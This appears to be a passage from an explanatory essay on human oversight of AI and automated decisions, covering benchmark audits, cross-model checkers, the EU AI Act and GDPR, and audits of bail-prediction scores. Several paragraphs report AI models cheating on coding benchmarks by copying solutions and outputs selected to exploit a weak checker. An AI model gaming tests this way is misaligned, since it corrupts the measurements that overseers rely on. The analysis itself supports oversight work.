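Training can also make a model's reasoning easier for people to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) cites an experiment that achieved this by training models to convince a weaker checker. However, critique and debate help only if a system finds the relevant passage. An overseer who receives no complaints can't conclude that a summary is complete, and reviewing many false complaints may take up the time that the help was meant to save.

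OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a method close to critique. The company wanted to find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of how well AI models write software. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the files for each flagged task, and a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they could use the automated analysis.

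The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. Neither total includes broken tasks that the first filter missed. If the engineers were right, the assisted researcher's detection rate was at most 80 per cent. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers selected as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. To find this fault, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is also the hard part of checking a summary.

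Using a second system to check the first adds little if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker shares 60 per cent of the producer's errors and approves all of those, but catches 90 per cent of the others. Its detection rate is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent. Adding another checker that shares the same errors, and independently catches 90 per cent of the others, raises this only to about 40 per cent. If the checkers shared no errors with the producer, adding the second would raise the rate from 90 to 99 per cent.

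*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested whether one language model can help detect another's errors. The first model answered a question, and the researchers measured how improbable that answer was under the second model. They scored this signal by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

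Checkers with these scores miss many errors. If the suspicion scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a checker at 0.73 that wrongly flags 10 per cent of right answers catches about 34 per cent of wrong ones. A checker at 0.59 with the same rate of false flags catches about 17 per cent.

Some pairs did much better. OLMo's uncertainty was useless for detecting its own errors on MMLU, scoring 0.50, but the signal from Qwen, a model of the same size from another family, scored 0.90. But a model from a different family isn't always better. When a small Llama model answered trivia questions without any source text, a larger Llama model scored 0.94 at detecting its errors and Qwen only 0.74. The larger Llama model also answered more of these questions correctly than Qwen did, so its extra knowledge may have mattered more than being from the same family as the small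 model.

An organisation should therefore measure how often two systems make the same mistakes on its own tasks, rather than assume that systems from different developers make different mistakes. All the models in this study had at most eight billion parameters, so it offers only indirect evidence about larger models that review long documents.

### When a check measures something else

The main objection to redesigning tasks is that a check may measure a substitute for the goal. In the payment example, the general rule was that nobody may receive more than the amount due, and a program that never pays anyone satisfies it. The agency's listed cases would expose that program. But tests written by experts can also be badly wrong, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that preceded SWE-bench Pro.

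SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model is given a description of a bug and changes the code, which then has to pass tests the model hasn't seen. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

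In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features missing from the description.

An overseer who trusted these tests would wrongly reject good code. The faulty problems make up at least 16 per cent of the whole set. The audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad code, because such tests make a problem look solved and OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed.

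OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit, which found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Yet the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the latest score must come from them.

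Models can pass such tasks because the tests check too little or because the models have access to the answers. OpenAI found that every model it tested had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

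Someone has to decide whether a copied solution counts as a success. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for one model depended greatly on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, 25 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 35 per cent if it counts as failure, and 47 per cent if the researchers discard those 25 attempts. The time horizon is therefore longer than eight hours under the first rule and shorter under the other two.

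A flawed check becomes less reliable when a system generates many outputs and keeps the one that scores best. In a small experiment, Reddy and Karmakar generated short arithmetic programs and selected one either by running them all on examples or by using a learned checker that judged only their surface features. Without selection, the average program gave the right output on about 8 per cent of the examples. With 2,048 candidates, the programs selected by running them reached 83 per cent. Those selected by the learned checker did best at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10 per cent by 2,048, even though the checker's scores kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, the quality of the checker's selections levelled off instead of falling. An overseer whose quick check works well on ordinary outputs could therefore do much worse on outputs selected to pass that check.

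An organisation can look for this problem by having people compare a sample of approved outputs with the goal itself. The agency could ask claimants whether they received the right payment, and the Home Office could compare completed forms with full transcripts. This takes a lot of work. The SWE-bench Pro audit required 1,430 reviews because five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks. The reviewers also need to agree on what a good result is, which is harder for a summary than for a benefit payment. Adding questions to the interview form would give the overseer a clearer standard, but that standard could still be the wrong one.

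## What the law requires and what to do when a decision cannot be checked

An agency can redesign some tasks so that an overseer has something to check. Other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will return to court, stay hard to verify however the agency divides or specifies them, but the law may still require a person to oversee them. In the European Union, the main oversight duties come from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data an organisation uses.

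### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to do five things:

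1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output
5. stop the system safely.

Deployers have duties too, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). Under Article 26, they must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and describe how they will implement oversight.

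A strict reading of Article 14 rules out any high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee. But the article doesn't define "effectively" or set a minimum detection rate, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance. An overseer could have all five abilities the article lists and still approve an asylum summary that omits the applicant's visit to the police. The Act therefore makes the provider responsible for ensuring that oversight is feasible, but doesn't require anyone to show this by testing.

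The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. The rule depends on their being able to do so, which is a reasonable assumption because they have two images to compare. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. People can also verify matches badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) cites a study in which London police judged a system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

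Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Its main duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Under the amended Article 113, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Articles 26 and 27 follow the same timetable.

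### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the AI Act's duties, did not amend the GDPR.

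Article 22 presumes that human intervention helps, and it doesn't require the organisation to show that the reviewer could recognise a wrong decision. Regulators have tried to exclude token reviews by insisting that human involvement be meaningful. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. But a reviewer could do well on all five and still have no way to check the decision.

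Green points out that the word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer, because the decision may then fall outside Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But many systems influence their users less strongly, and Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When is a decision automated?* that the legal definitions fail to capture this variety.

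The rate at which reviewers agree with an automated system is, by itself, little evidence of how well they check its decisions, although some guidance suggests treating decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree too often. In its 2025 report on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were wrong 5 per cent of the time, a perfect overseer would agree with it in 95 per cent of cases, but so would an overseer who rejected one recommendation in twenty at random and caught only 5 per cent of the errors.

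### Testing for compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could work through a checklist, confirming for example that overseers have had training and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation could tick every box while its overseers missed most errors. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This produces evidence of how well the oversight works, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system.

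Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test for cases where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

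The EDPS partly combines them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which it wrote for EU institutions and does not intend as a formal compliance test. Besides training and documentation, it recommends measuring error detection and how often overseers override the system, and auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 per cent. It also recommends planting anomalies, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly overseers respond.

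Planted errors partly solve the problem of missing standards, because whoever plants an error knows what it is. An agency could delete a crucial fact from a sound asylum summary and see whether the official notices. If officials caught 80 of 100 such errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 71 and 87 per cent. But a court could not plant a wrong prediction about a defendant, because nobody knows at the time which predictions are wrong. It could only plant a wrong input, such as another person's criminal record. A good result would show that judges notice mistakes in the file, but not that they can recognise a bad prediction.

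### Keeping the duty and improving the conditions

The EDPS wants to keep human oversight as one safeguard among several and give overseers a realistic chance of doing it well. Several of its examples show how an organisation can make its own overseers ineffective. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

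In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent welfare recipients debt notices without properly reviewing the debts, because targets rewarded the number of notices. Reviewers could have checked many of these debts against payslips, so more time and different targets might have prevented much of the harm.

The EDPS recommends basing review time on the kind of judgement required. An overseer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Where a task has no objective answer, the organisation should give overseers criteria for a good decision. For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS recommends a second reviewer, who can work without seeing the first reviewer's opinion. The 2026 checklist adds limits on overseers' workloads and the power for overseers to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

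These measures address almost everything about the overseer's situation except missing information. Two reviewers who see only the summary will both miss what it leaves out. Good conditions also may not change what overseers want. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

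The EDPS accepts that human oversight can't make every system acceptable. It would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, and in its checklist it advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention. That check works only if overseers can tell when to intervene. If they can't see a system's errors, the system will appear to need little intervention, and so may pass more easily than one whose errors are obvious.

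### Evidence before use

Green thinks the duty itself is misguided. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. In his view, the evidence shows that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often do no better when given explanations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

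He argues that these policies also do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

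He proposes that an agency do the following before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

1. It rules out uses that violate fundamental rights, whatever their accuracy.
2. It assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other two cases people decide by default, and the algorithm has a role only if rigorous research shows a benefit.
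3. It tests whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and plans how to monitor them later.
4. It publishes its justification and obtains approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

Unlike Article 14 or Article 22, this procedure requires someone to show that oversight works. It also takes account of the task, since a decision that needs much discretion usually has an unclear goal or several defensible solutions.

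Green's claim about human ability is too broad, however. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. That may be true of predictions, which supply much of his evidence, but an overseer with good tests can check a change to payment software far more easily than write it. He acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how far better design could help. Still, the medical students who ignored a drug reference on their screens are a good reason to demand evidence that oversight works even when checking is easy.

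Agencies find it hardest to provide the required evidence when a goal is unclear and people disagree about which decisions are wrong. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, so this difficulty counts against using the algorithm. But if an official decides alone instead, those decisions will be just as hard to evaluate.

### Documenting where supervision fails

Manheim and Homewood take a position between these two. They think oversight and control can work for limited, well-understood systems, but that no existing method is enough for some others. They therefore think outsiders should be able to examine an organisation's argument that its methods suffice. Their documentation scheme has seven fields. The entries below illustrate how a court might fill them in when a judge reviews a score predicting whether a defendant will return.

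| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Method | The judge reviews the score before deciding on release |
| Time and type | During operation, human control |
| Risks addressed | Needless detention, missed hearings |
| Human involvement | The judge sees the score and the file, and may disregard the score |
| Feasibility conditions | The judge can recognise a wrong score during a short hearing |
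| Failure modes | Wrong records, deference to the score, harmful overrides |
| Review plan | A yearly comparison of scores with attendance |

The judge cannot meet the conditions in the feasibility entry when the records are correct but the prediction is wrong. An honest court would have to narrow its claim to say that the review protects only against bad inputs.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest measuring supervision by multiplying the share of cases covered, the share of failures detected and the share of detected failures corrected. If an agency audits 10 per cent of its decisions, detects 80 per cent of the errors among them and corrects 90 per cent of those, it corrects 7.2 per cent of all errors. This measure makes weak supervision hard to disguise, but calculating it also requires knowing how many errors there were.

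The scheme doesn't stop a company from writing optimistic entries, so external review matters. Green would also ask for experimental evidence, since an experiment in which judges recognise wrong scores is stronger evidence than a convincing argument that they can.

### Options other than checking each decision

An organisation that cannot check individual decisions can still audit results over many cases, let people appeal, limit what the system does, make someone liable for harm, or leave the decision to a person. Most of these options still depend on some of the four properties.

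| Option | Goal clarity | Few paths | Solution specificity | Verifiability | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of aggregate results | Needed | Not needed | Helpful | By results, over many cases | Results for people refused as well as those accepted |
| Appeal and reversal | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | By authority or new evidence | A person who suspects an error, harm that someone can undo |
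| Limits on scope | Needed for the limit | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the limit only | A way to recognise cases outside it |
| Liability | Needed for a standard of care | Helpful | Not needed | After the harm | A link between the decision and the harm |
| Not automating | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | A competent person with enough time |

Audits can reveal patterns across many cases, but they usually come too late for the people already harmed. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system is uncertain. Audits can mislead when the decisions affect the data. If a system predicts more crime in one district and sends more police there, they will record more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction.

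Appeals use knowledge that the overseer lacks. An asylum applicant knows that she went to the police, and if she receives a copy of the summary, she can see that it doesn't mention this. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know that they can appeal. People rarely appeal against errors in their favour, so successful appeals are a poor measure of a system's overall error rate.

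Limits on a system's scope, such as a ban on automatic payments above £1,000, are easiest to enforce when a program can apply them. A rule that sends "unusual" cases to an official is much weaker. The EDPS notes that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, and may continue even when they register high uncertainty.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors that no overseer would catch. But if a claimant must prove that the decision was wrong, the company is protected when nobody can check it. A law can avoid this by making the company liable for inadequate testing, or for certain kinds of harm regardless of fault. Manheim and Homewood add that companies then have an incentive to hide failures, or not to look for them.

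Leaving the decision to a person removes the machine's errors and its influence, but it doesn't make the decision any easier to verify.

### The prediction about the defendant

If a European court used such a prediction, the system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, governs personal data in criminal cases and similarly restricts solely automated decisions. A judge could satisfy these rules by understanding the prediction and remaining free to reject it, without knowing whether it was right.

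The court could audit its results because the goal is clear and attendance is on record, but only for the defendants it released. Suppose it releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 miss their hearings. The court still has no direct evidence of how many of the 300 detained defendants would have returned, and all of them might have.

Comparing judges can provide some of the missing information about detained defendants. Suppose a more lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 miss their hearings. If this judge would release everyone whom the stricter judge releases, the extra 100 defendants account for 30 of the missed hearings. The stricter judge therefore detains about 70 people in this group who would have returned. We can't tell from the comparison which people they are, or how many of the 200 whom neither judge releases would have returned.

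An appeal could correct a false record or a failure to consider relevant evidence. But a higher court can't establish that the defendant would have returned to court, and it can't give back the weeks already spent in detention. The lack of proof also makes it harder to hold the judge liable, and judges are usually immune from such claims. The company that supplies the score could still be liable for a miscalculation or inadequate testing.

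Limiting the system's scope is more promising. The court could let the system recommend release but never detention, and show the judge no score in other cases. It could then check every recommendation that a judge followed by recording whether the defendant attended the hearing. If 60 of 400 defendants released this way missed their hearings, the true rate would probably be between 12 and 19 per cent, and a court that had set a limit of 10 per cent could suspend the system. Judges might begin to treat the absence of a recommendation as a reason to detain. The court could check for this by comparing how often it detained similar defendants before and after introducing the system.

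If judges did respond in that way, or the court could not afford the audit, the court would do better not to use the system. Release decisions balance the risk of a missed hearing against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty, and Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges to give risk more weight. A judge deciding without a score also makes predictions that nobody can verify, but avoids this effect.
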